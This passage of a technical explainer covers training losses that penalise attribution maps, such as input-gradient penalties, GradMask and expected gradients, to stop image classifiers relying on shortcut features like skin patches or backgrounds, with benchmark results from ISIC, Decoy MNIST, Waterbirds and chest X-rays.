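# Training losses that use attribution maps to remove shortcut features from vision networks

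## Shortcut features, attribution maps and how correction is measured

An image classifier can reach the right label for a reason that has nothing to do with the class. In a much-studied example from dermatology, *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used a set of skin lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), with 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant cases. Coloured patches lie on the skin beside the lesion in about half of the benign photographs and in none of the malignant ones. A network can therefore answer "benign" whenever it detects a patch and be right every time in training, and Rieger and colleagues found that a network trained in the usual way did rely on the patches. This rule is dangerous outside the training data. *S²COPE* (2026), which describes a system for finding recurring visual concepts in a set of images, reports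 that adding a patch to photographs of malignant lesions that a classifier had got right made 74.9% of its answers wrong.

The patch is a shortcut feature: it predicts the label in the training data but not where the network will be used. The shape and colour of the lesion are core features, which belong to the class itself. One family of methods tries to remove shortcut features during training. These methods estimate which parts of each image the network's answer depends on, and penalise the network for depending on the wrong parts.

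### Why ordinary training keeps a shortcut

A classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns pixel values into a probability for each class. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those probabilities are on the training images. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 when *p* = 0.99. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images. Ordinary training uses only the classification loss, and the papers call it empirical risk minimisation. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further. For example, Rieger and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection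 of labelled photographs, froze its early layers and adjusted only the last ones on skin images.

The loss depends on an image only through the predicted probabilities, so it does not distinguish a patch from a lesion. If detecting patches raises *p* on half of the benign images, gradient descent strengthens the weights that detect patches. Once the shortcut has pushed *p* close to 1 on an image, that image contributes almost nothing to the learning of core features, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of the correct class is *p* − 1, which is then close to zero.

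*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) isolated the effect with images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither condition held. Either rule alone classifies every image correctly, yet the networks learned the corner rule on every restart and switched to the other only when a penalty discouraged use of the corners. The corners can match in four ways and the top pixels can differ in 24, so the corner rule may be easier to learn. Ross and colleagues warn that if held-out data contain the same shortcut, validation accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in use.

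### Attribution maps and masks

An attribution map is an array with one score per pixel or region, estimating how much that pixel or region contributes to the network's output. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. It measures how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed, whereas training differentiates with respect to the weights and keeps the image fixed. The input gradient is a local measure, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it can be near zero even at pixels that matter when the network classifies an image with great confidence.

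Other maps are less detailed but more stable or faster to compute. Grad-CAM weights the feature channels of a late network layer by their gradients to produce a coarse grid, often seven cells by seven, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Occlusion blanks out one square of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

An object mask *M* is 1 on pixels the network may use and 0 elsewhere. An irrelevance mask *A* is the reverse, with 1 on pixels the network should ignore. For ISIC, *A* covers the patch. Rieger and colleagues made these masks by using a program to split each photograph into segments of similar colour, then keeping the segments whose colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Such a mask covers only the shortcut that somebody has noticed. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*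 that the ISIC masks do not mark every misleading correlation in the photographs.

### Measures of behaviour

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test images drawn in the same way as the training images, so the shortcut is present in both. It can be high even for a bad network. On the ISIC counts above, a program that labelled every image "benign" would score 89%.

Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups and compute accuracy within each. ISIC has three groups, which are benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant. Under ordinary training, Heo and colleagues measured accuracies of 96.5%, 55.9% and 79.6% on these groups, respectively. Average-group accuracy is the plain mean of the three, 77.3%, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the three, usually from the group where the shortcut misleads. (Published figures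 can differ slightly because some papers find the worst group in each training run and then average across runs.) *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports more recent figures for ordinary training of 82.0% on average and 51.7% in the worst group, so better training methods have not eliminated the problem.

The patch may not explain all of the 41-point gap between benign ISIC images with and without one, since Heo and colleagues observed that the patched images show the lesion at a smaller scale and may be easier anyway. The data also contain no malignant lesions with a patch, so worst-group accuracy reflects the shortcut's harm only through false alarms on benign lesions. The missed cancers appear only when someone inserts a patch into an image of a malignant lesion, as in the *S²COPE* test.

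For medical images, many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of diseased patients a network flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the network tends to score healthy images higher than diseased ones.

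### The other test sets

**Decoy MNIST** is the simplest. Ross and colleagues took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, and put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In training, the square's shade is 255 − 25*y* for digit *y*, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 a nearly black one. In testing, the shade is random. Their small network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. On the unaltered digits, the same network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing, so the decoy raised the training score slightly and lowered the test score by 41 points. Heo and colleagues use the same name for a harder set, in which the decoy fills half the image and changes sides at random. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 15.1% on that set. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

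**Waterbirds-100** replaces the artificial square with a natural background. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new scenes. According to *ExMap* (2024), the waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, the water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo or broadleaf forest. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set contains 3,694 landbirds, all on land, and 1,101 waterbirds, all on water. In the test set, half of each class appears on the wrong background. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave 69.8% average-group and 34.3% worst-group accuracy. The milder Waterbirds-95 includes 240 training images that break the pattern, and ordinary training on it gave 73.1% worst-group accuracy. Half of the validation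 images in Waterbirds-100 also show the wrong background, so tuning a method on them uses information that the training set lacks.

The two **chest X-ray** datasets come from *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019). In the first, the task is to detect an enlarged heart in images from PadChest and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In training, 90% of the ill patients come from PadChest, and in testing, 90% come from the NIH. In the second, the task is to detect pneumonia, which is correlated with whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. This correlation also reverses between training and testing. On the heart task, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 when disease and source were unrelated and 0.70 when they were correlated. On the pneumonia task, it reached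 0.76 when disease and beam direction were unrelated and 0.20 when they were correlated. An AUC of 0.20 means that in four out of five pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the network scored the healthy patient as more likely to be ill.

These X-rays also test the assumption, built into the other sets, that a mask can cover the shortcut. A mask can cover a grey square, but a change of camera view alters the lungs, shoulders and torso together, so part of the shortcut lies inside any region a doctor would mark as relevant. For the heart task, the mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the image, and for pneumonia, the masks are boxes around the diseased area.

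### Overlap of map and mask

The other thing to measure is the map itself. The common score is intersection over union (IoU). Viviano and colleagues keep as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains, call that set *S*, and compute

IoU = |*S* ∩ *M*| / |*S* ∪ *M*|.

If the mask has 100 pixels and 60 of the 100 pixels with the highest attribution scores fall inside it, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. The pointing game is cruder and checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside the mask. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) proposes the energy score, which is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask.

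Overlap describes only the attribution map, but under ordinary training there is some evidence that it tracks the network's behaviour, measured as accuracy under a changed distribution. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds matched their background. As the correlation rose, a continuous variant of IoU between map and bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell much further, from 81% to 21%.

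The link between map location and performance is loose once anything else about training changes. When Petryk and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in the loss on Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 34.8%, while the share of maps that peaked on the bird dropped from 46% to 26%. In the X-ray experiments, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC across their trained networks, though a synthetic test set had shown a clear one. Part of the explanation is that a map gives a location but, as Serianni and colleagues note, doesn't show which colour, shape or texture the network picked up there.

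The newest evidence concerns single decisions and comes from Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026). In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, they trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions from each at three sites in the United States and Vietnam. They tested whether findings were more likely to be correct when attribution was concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, this measure did not separate correct from false findings at the training hospital (AUC 0.48), but did to some extent in Hanoi (0.62). In combination with the network's confidence, its relation to correctness changed sign between the two hospitals, probably in large part because the network flags different findings at each. Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector never improved it by more than 0.011. They reason that a confident false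 alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest. Whether a map identifies correct findings is a narrower question than whether a network depends on a shortcut, but the results are evidence against treating a plausible map as a sign of a sound decision.

The distinction matters more when training acts on the attribution map directly. A method that optimises overlap will tend to increase it, so only a test in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer can establish whether the network's behaviour also changed.

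### Three routes to a correction

The first route adds a guidance loss, multiplied by a guidance weight λ, to the classification loss. The guidance loss compares the attribution map with the mask, and λ sets how strongly this comparison counts. In Ross and colleagues' version, the guidance loss penalises input gradients wherever *A* is 1. This route needs masks during training but no images that break the shortcut. Heo and colleagues see that as its advantage over methods that balance groups of images, since the missing groups may be hard to find in medicine.

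Another option is to change the data so that the shortcut is absent, hidden or uninformative. The *S²COPE* experiment filtered out patched photographs and retrained only the final classification step. The rate at which an inserted patch spoiled a correct answer fell only from 74.9% to 59.9%, and about one patched image in six had escaped the filter. Filtering cannot help on Waterbirds-100, where every training image has the matching background, so researchers have to make new images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does this for Waterbirds with a detector that learns to separate bird from background using 287 hand-labelled masks.

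The last approach edits the weights of a trained network without changing the training procedure, targeting the part that carries the shortcut. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies this to ISIC classifiers, using photographs in which clean skin from elsewhere in the image covers the patch, and compares the result with fine-tuning.

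## A loss that penalises gradients on irrelevant pixels

Ross and colleagues published the first influential guidance loss in 2017, and Ghitu and colleagues still used it as a main baseline in 2025. The underlying idea is older. In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun penalised the derivative of the loss with respect to every input, which made the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input and could improve accuracy on new data. Ross and colleagues applied such a penalty only to pixels that somebody had marked as irrelevant. For one training image, their loss is

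L = −log *p* + λ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂*T*/∂*x*ᵢ)² + β Σⱼ *w*ⱼ², with *T* = Σₖ log *p*ₖ.

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. The middle term is the guidance loss, multiplied by the guidance weight λ. *T* is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes, and ∂*T*/∂*x*ᵢ is the input gradient of *T* at pixel *i*. The irrelevance mask *A* keeps this gradient at pixels the network should ignore and sets it to zero elsewhere. Squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally. The last term is weight decay, a constant β times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. Ross and colleagues set β to 0.0001.

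An image without a mask has *A* = 0 at every pixel, so its guidance loss is zero, but it still contributes to the classification loss. Researchers can therefore draw masks for only some of the images. If *A* is 1 everywhere, the loss penalises all input gradients. Ross (2018) shows in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this loss is almost the same as the 1992 method when *T* keeps only the log-probability of the correct class.

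Ross and colleagues also considered enlarging gradients on relevant pixels, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. When the network is confident, gradients can be close to zero even on core features, so a small gradient there doesn't indicate a fault. A loss that enlarged it could make the network less confident about an image it already classifies well. Gradients on irrelevant pixels should be zero on every image, which gives the loss a clear target.

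The mask can differ from image to image, which matters on Decoy MNIST, where the grey square moves between corners. The method also leaves the image intact. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because even a hand-drawn mask may be imprecise, and because methods that alter pixels need a rule for replacing them.

Speed was another reason to use input gradients. The main alternative at the time was LIME, which explains an answer by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST image and the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Training makes many passes over the data, and at those speeds one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take more than 25 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients.

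### One training step

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the network turns a batch of images into class probabilities. These give the cross-entropy and the sum *T*. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from *T* through every layer to the input pixels, which gives the derivative of *T* with respect to each pixel. Multiplying by *A* sets the derivatives at permitted pixels to zero, and the guidance loss is the sum of the squares of the others.

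The loss now contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, and gradient descent needs the derivative of the whole loss with respect to the weights. Training therefore requires a second differentiation, through the calculation that produced the first derivative. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the forward pass and the backward pass to the pixels as one network of twice the depth, in which every weight appears twice. Ordinary backpropagation through this longer network gives the required derivative, and standard software does it in a few lines of code. The calculation does not have to form the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which would be enormous for a large network.

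The extra pass still takes time. Etmann counts the large operations, such as convolutions and matrix multiplications, in a network of *L* layers. An ordinary training step takes 2*L* − 1 operations, and a step with a general gradient penalty takes 5*L* − 2. The network that Ross and colleagues used has three layers of weights, so each step takes 13 operations instead of 5. With 18 layers, it takes 88 instead of 35, or roughly two and a half times as much computation.

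Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivative with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. The penalty can still train the network because the slope of each piece is a product of weights, which gives the penalty a useful derivative with respect to those weights. The slope also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but Etmann argues that this causes little trouble in practice because training averages the penalty over a batch of images, which smooths the jumps.

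### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose a classifier computes a raw score, the logit *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, from a core feature *x*₁ and a shortcut feature *x*₂, then converts it to the probability of class 1, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). In a training image of class 1, both features equal 1. Any two weights that add up to 4 then give a logit of 4, a probability of 0.982 and a cross-entropy of 0.018. The table compares three such pairs, using λ = 0.01.

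| Weights (core, shortcut) | Cross-entropy | Squared shortcut gradient | Cross-entropy plus λ × penalty | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.018 | 8.4 | 0.102 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 3.7 | 0.055 | 8 |
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | 16 |

These classifiers have the same cross-entropy on this image, but the guidance loss is lower for the one that ignores the shortcut. The weight decay penalty is lower for the even split, because squaring penalises one large weight more than two medium ones. Weight decay alone would therefore keep the shortcut in this example.

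The gradient in the table follows from the definition of *T*. With two classes, *T* = log *p* + log(1 − *p*). The derivative of log *p* with respect to the logit is 1 − *p*, and that of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*, so

∂*T*/∂*x*₂ = (1 − 2*p*) · *w*₂.

For weights (1, 3), this is −0.964 × 3 = −2.89, and its square is 8.4.

Differentiating again shows what one step of gradient descent does to these weights. Leaving weight decay aside, the derivative of the cross-entropy is −0.018 with respect to each weight, so ordinary training would raise both equally. The derivative of the squared gradient is 6.19 with respect to the shortcut weight and 0.61 with respect to the core weight. At λ = 0.01, the total derivatives are +0.044 for the shortcut weight and −0.012 for the core weight. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the shortcut weight falls and the core weight rises, as intended.

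At λ = 0.1, the total for the core weight becomes +0.043, and both weights fall because the classifier can shrink the factor 1 − 2*p* by becoming less confident. Halving both weights, for example, reduces the squared shortcut gradient from 8.4 to 1.3 and raises cross-entropy from 0.018 to 0.127, but the shortcut still contributes the same share of the logit. If λ is large enough, the drop in the penalty outweighs the rise in cross-entropy, so a strong penalty can weaken the core feature together with the shortcut.

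### The decision boundary and GradMask

The factor 1 − 2*p* is also zero at the decision boundary, where *p* = 0.5, so the penalty disappears there however large the shortcut weight is. With weights (1, 3), an image with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = −1 has a logit of zero, so its guidance loss is zero even though the slightest change in the shortcut would decide the predicted class. The penalty is similarly weak early in training, when the network gives both classes a probability near 0.5, and it strengthens only as the network becomes confident.

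How much this matters depends on how close the training images are to the decision boundary. Cross-entropy pushes them away from it, and at *p* = 0.9 the squared factor is already 0.64. The sum over classes even has an advantage over log *p* alone on images that the network classifies confidently. If *T* contained only log *p*, the squared shortcut gradient for weights (1, 3) would be 0.003 instead of 8.4, because log *p* is almost flat when *p* is close to 1. However, Ross and colleagues found the sum only slightly more stable than the log-probability of the predicted class and described the two as comparable.

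Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, proposed a loss for two classes that does not vanish at the boundary. It differentiates the difference between the two outputs:

‖*A* · ∂|*z*₁ − *z*₀|/∂*x*‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Viviano and colleagues, who include all four of the GradMask researchers, specify that *z*₁ and *z*₀ are the logits. In the worked example, the difference between the logits is *z* itself, so the size of its shortcut gradient is 3 on either side of the boundary and at any level of confidence. A classifier can no longer reduce the penalty just by shifting all its logits towards zero with a constant, although it can still do so by shrinking its weights. Had the formula used probabilities, the gradient would have been 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*₂, which is largest at the boundary and only 0.11 at *p* = 0.982.

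Simpson and colleagues justified their choice differently, arguing that a feature which moves both outputs equally does no harm and that the loss should act only on whatever increases the distinction between the classes. Penalising logits also takes less computation. By Etmann's count, it needs 4*L* − 1 large operations per step in a ReLU network instead of 5*L* − 2, because part of the second differentiation drops out.

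The gains in the original tests were small. Simpson and colleagues trained networks on 64 or 128 medical scans, with masks that excluded everything outside the organ or tumour, and averaged the results over 20 runs. AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on scans of pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. All the changes except the fall on brain tumours were smaller than the standard deviation of the runs without the penalty. The scans contained no planted shortcut, so the tests measure whether the penalty reduces overfitting in small datasets and provide little evidence about whether it removes a known shortcut. GradMask is also defined only for two classes, so it can't be used for tasks such as digit recognition.

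### Results with planted shortcuts

Decoy MNIST tests the 2017 loss more directly. Under ordinary training, the network scored 55% when the shade of the grey square no longer matched the digit. Ross and colleagues then marked the square as irrelevant in every training image and set λ to 1,000. Test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on unaltered MNIST. Both networks had the same architecture and weight decay, so the improvement came from the guidance loss.

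They found a similar effect in a small dataset without images. Each of its 100 examples joined four measurements of a flower to 30 measurements of a tumour, and a network could use either part to predict the label. An ordinary network scored 92%, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those four inputs, the network scored almost exactly the same with and without them.

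Newer results on Decoy MNIST confirm the direction of the effect and leave a larger gap. Ghitu and colleagues, using a network with one wide hidden layer, report these accuracies:

| Training loss | Average-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| 2017 loss | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Best newer variant (2025) | 97.0% | 94.7% |

The newer variant limits how much the gradient can change when the marked pixels take other values, while the 2017 loss controls the gradient only at the values in the training image. On ISIC, the 2017 loss produced a smaller gain in worst-group accuracy, 11 points, and lowered average accuracy.

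The comparison with cross-entropy in this table is less well controlled than the one from 2017, because Ghitu and colleagues trained their baseline without weight decay. They also found that weight decay had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. With the other settings fixed, the accuracy of the 2017 loss on Decoy MNIST hardly changed with the share of training images that had masks, but it fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value. When they reduced weight decay in proportion to that share, accuracy did fall as masks became scarcer. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, weight decay was either the main source of the improvement or an essential part of it.

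Weight decay favoured the shortcut in the worked example, but that example is linear, so its logit has the same slope everywhere. In a deep network, the slope at a training image may be a poor guide to the slope a short distance away. Weight decay makes the network smoother, so a small gradient at the training image is better evidence of a small effect nearby. Ghitu and colleagues point out that weight decay smooths the network with respect to all features, relevant or not, and can therefore hamper the learning of core features. Heo and colleagues saw a related problem on their harder decoy set, where the gradient penalty also reduced the digit's contribution.

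Viviano and colleagues tested the 2017 loss and GradMask on another artificial task, with 500 training images that contained either one cross or two. A small box sat in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two, and the test images reversed this rule. An ordinarily trained network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0, the worst possible score. Both losses kept the network from settling on the box, but training was unstable and neither reached the best achievable performance. The network had 18 layers, compared with three in the 2017 experiments, so the loss may not work as easily on larger networks as it did in the original Decoy MNIST experiment.

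### The number of masks

Ross and colleagues tested how many masks the method needs on the five-by-five colour images, where ordinary training always learned the corner rule instead of the one based on the top-middle pixels. They marked the corners as irrelevant in a growing number of images and checked where the largest input gradients fell on 1,000 test images. The network switched to the top-middle rule once about 1,000 training images, 5% of the training set, were annotated. Over a wide range of settings in between, it used a mixture of the two rules. Too few masks or too small a λ can therefore reduce a network's dependence on the shortcut without eliminating it.

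Fifty annotated images were enough when every batch contained some of them, which applied the penalty at every step. Batches held 256 images, so if the 50 had been scattered at random through the training set, a typical batch would have contained one or none. Many steps would then have followed the classification loss alone and could have restored the shortcut.

A different guidance loss gave a similar result on a variant of Decoy MNIST with squares in all four corners. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports 72.5% accuracy for a network trained with the decoys and 98.7% for one trained without them. Fine-tuning with masks on 189 of the 54,000 training images narrowed the gap to 1.7 points.

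Masks can also replace some of the labelled data. On the colour images, Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, and the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But a mask that removes an easy shortcut can increase the amount of data a network needs. When they penalised the corners instead, accuracy was lower than with no mask until the training set passed a certain size, probably because the rule left for the network to use is harder to learn.

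### Choosing the guidance weight

Researchers usually choose a setting such as λ by training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on validation images. Ross and colleagues advise against this when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. The grey square slightly raised the training score on Decoy MNIST, so models that used it would tend to score higher on validation images with matching squares, and the search would tend to select a λ close to zero.

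They instead recommend raising λ until the guidance loss, multiplied by λ, is about as large as the cross-entropy. If it is much smaller, the mask may have little effect on training, while if it is much larger, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest where the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, and an error of a factor of ten made no significant difference.

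A rule about relative size is more useful than a recommended value because the size of a gradient depends on the units of the input. If a researcher rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and the network still computes the same function, each input gradient becomes 255 times larger and the squared penalty about 65,000 times larger. The value of 1,000 that worked for Ross and colleagues could therefore be far too large or too small elsewhere.

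The rule needs no images that break the shortcut, but it is only a heuristic. It was tested on small networks, and matching the size of the two terms does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the marked pixels. For their task with crosses, Viviano and colleagues instead searched for λ between 0.0001 and 10, using validation images in which the box had changed sides. Such images give a reliable signal, but they are some of the data that guidance losses are meant to do without.

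### Training without masks

Masks also require somebody to know what the shortcut is. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a variant called find-another-explanation. They first train a network without a mask and compute its input gradients on every training image. They then mark each pixel whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one, which typically selects 2% to 5% of pixels. These marks become the irrelevance mask for a second network, which must classify the images some other way. The mask for a third network combines the marks from the first two, and so on. The process ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop moving to new pixels, and an expert then inspects the networks and chooses one.

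On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third had low accuracy and noisy gradients even when λ was raised from 1,000 to 1,000,000, as expected, since the dataset has only two valid rules. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of ordinary training on unaltered digits, although no annotations marked the grey squares. By the last round, some networks were using the squares again.

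The procedure finds different rules but cannot determine which is correct. It worked on Decoy MNIST because the first network relied on the shortcut. If the first network had relied on the digit, the same penalty would have pushed the second towards the shortcut. The expert therefore has to choose between the networks using maps of individual pixels, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that single pixels often mean little to a person.

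The method is also limited when the first network uses several features at once. In his thesis, Ross gives the example of two classes in a plane, one in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate is enough to separate them, but an ordinary network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. The gradients with respect to both coordinates are then large everywhere, so the mask is 1 throughout and the second network receives a uniform penalty that does not steer it towards an alternative.

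Such mixtures may be common. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) built a dataset with eight inputs in which any of four separate rules gave the right label. Logistic regression learned a mixture of the rules, scoring 99% in training but between 49% and 75% on tests that isolated each rule. Decision trees and ordinary neural networks also learned mixtures.

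Their remedy is to train several networks at the same time and penalise similarity between their input gradients. For each pair of networks *f* and *g*, the loss adds cos²(∇*f*, ∇*g*), the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This term is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, this produced one network with a horizontal boundary and one with a vertical boundary. With eight inputs, it recovered rules very close to the original four. The method uses gradients of the log-odds, which for two classes equal the logit difference used in GradMask, rather than gradients of the probabilities, which can become so small on confident examples that they round to zero.

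The penalty is harder to apply to photographs, because two networks could satisfy it with gradients at right angles and still learn the same rule. They could use alternate pixels of the same object, or place large gradients on pixels that never vary in the training data, which would not reduce their accuracy. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore suggest first training a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers, ideally ones that correspond to properties such as size and position, and then comparing the gradients with respect to those numbers instead of the pixels.

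## Choosing the attribution method, the layer and the concept

The losses described so far penalise the input gradient or something close to it, but a guidance loss can use other attribution maps. The map must be differentiable with respect to the weights. This rules out maps thresholded to black and white, because a small change in a weight usually leaves them unchanged. The map must also be quick to compute, since training recomputes it for every image in every batch. Occlusion with 16-pixel squares would need 196 extra forward passes for one 224 × 224 image. Finally, the map must be faithful to the network. If a feature can change the prediction while its score stays near zero, training can reduce the guidance loss without reducing the network's dependence on that feature.

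### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The smallest change to the 2017 loss is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives the score *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *f* is usually the logit of one class. In a linear network without constant terms, this score is exactly the pixel's share of the output, and the scores of all pixels add up to *f*. The score takes almost the same amount of computation as the plain gradient.

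The weakness is that a pixel with the value zero always scores zero. On Decoy MNIST, the square has the value 255 beside the digit 0 but only 30 beside the digit 9. If the gradients are equal, the dark square's squared score is 72 times smaller than the bright square's, so the penalty barely acts on the dark square even though both are equally informative shortcuts.

The plain gradient and its product with the input also fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose *f* = min(*x*, 1) and the shortcut pixel *x* has the value 2. Setting the pixel to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, but both scores are zero because the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero.

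Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference image *x*′, often a black one, to the actual image:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true effect of removing the pixel. For a whole image, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). However, computing the integral requires gradients at many points on the path. With 50 points, a training step would need roughly 50 times the extra computation of the 2017 penalty. A pixel that equals the reference still scores zero, so the scores miss black shortcuts when the reference is black.

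Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients in 2019 with training in mind. Their method draws the reference from the training images and averages over the draws:

EGᵢ = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ],

where *x*′ is a random training image and α a random number between 0 and 1. A black pixel now gets a score whenever the reference is brighter at that point. A training step can use a single draw per image and leave the averaging to the many steps that follow. One draw is noisy, and the square of a noisy estimate is on average the square of the true score plus the variance of the noise. A squared penalty therefore discourages variation between draws as well. On an irrelevant pixel this does little harm, because every draw is zero once the network ignores the pixel.

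### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM's coarse grid usually comes from the last convolutional layer. Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*-th channel of that layer, with *n* cells, and let *y* be the logit of the class. The channel weights *a*ₖ and the map, with negative values set to zero, are

*a*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ, mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ *a*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ).

This map suits a training loss because the gradient is computed only from the logit back to the last convolutional layer. Many networks, including ResNets, average each channel over its cells and then apply one linear layer with weights *w*ₖ. The derivative in the formula is then *w*ₖ/*n* in every cell, so the map is proportional to max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ) and training on it needs no second differentiation.

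The drawback is low spatial precision. On an image 224 pixels wide, each of the seven cells in a row covers 32 pixels, so a mask cannot separate a small patch from a lesion in the same cell. Each cell also draws on an area much larger than the square it covers, so a cell over a bird may carry information about the water around it. Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against a class, so a skin patch that lowers the logit for "malignant" does not appear in the map for that class. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* compares several networks and layers for attribution-based training.

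### Relevance propagation and B-cos networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer, unit *i* receives the relevance

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ *z*ᵢ′ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

Without constant terms, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the logit. In a ReLU network of this kind, the basic rule gives the same result as the input times the gradient, so practical versions modify it, partly to avoid numerical instability. If two contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, a relevance of 1 turns into scores of 50 and −49, and a loss built on such ratios would produce erratic training steps. Adding a small constant to the denominator, or giving more weight to positive contributions, makes the map more stable but moves it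 away from the network's arithmetic.

Transformers need extra rules because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the image. The attention weights determine how much each image patch draws from the others, and the values are what it draws. AttnLRP, an extension from 2024, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. It replaces the softmax that produces the attention weights with a linear approximation around the current input, and passes relevance unchanged through normalisation layers. A single backward pass then gives the whole map. The equal split is a convention, so the map does not show whether a shortcut worked through the attention weights or through the values.

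B-cos networks make the explanation part of the architecture. An ordinary linear unit computes *w* · *x*. A B-cos unit scales *w* to length 1 and computes

(*w* · *x*) · |cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B*−1),

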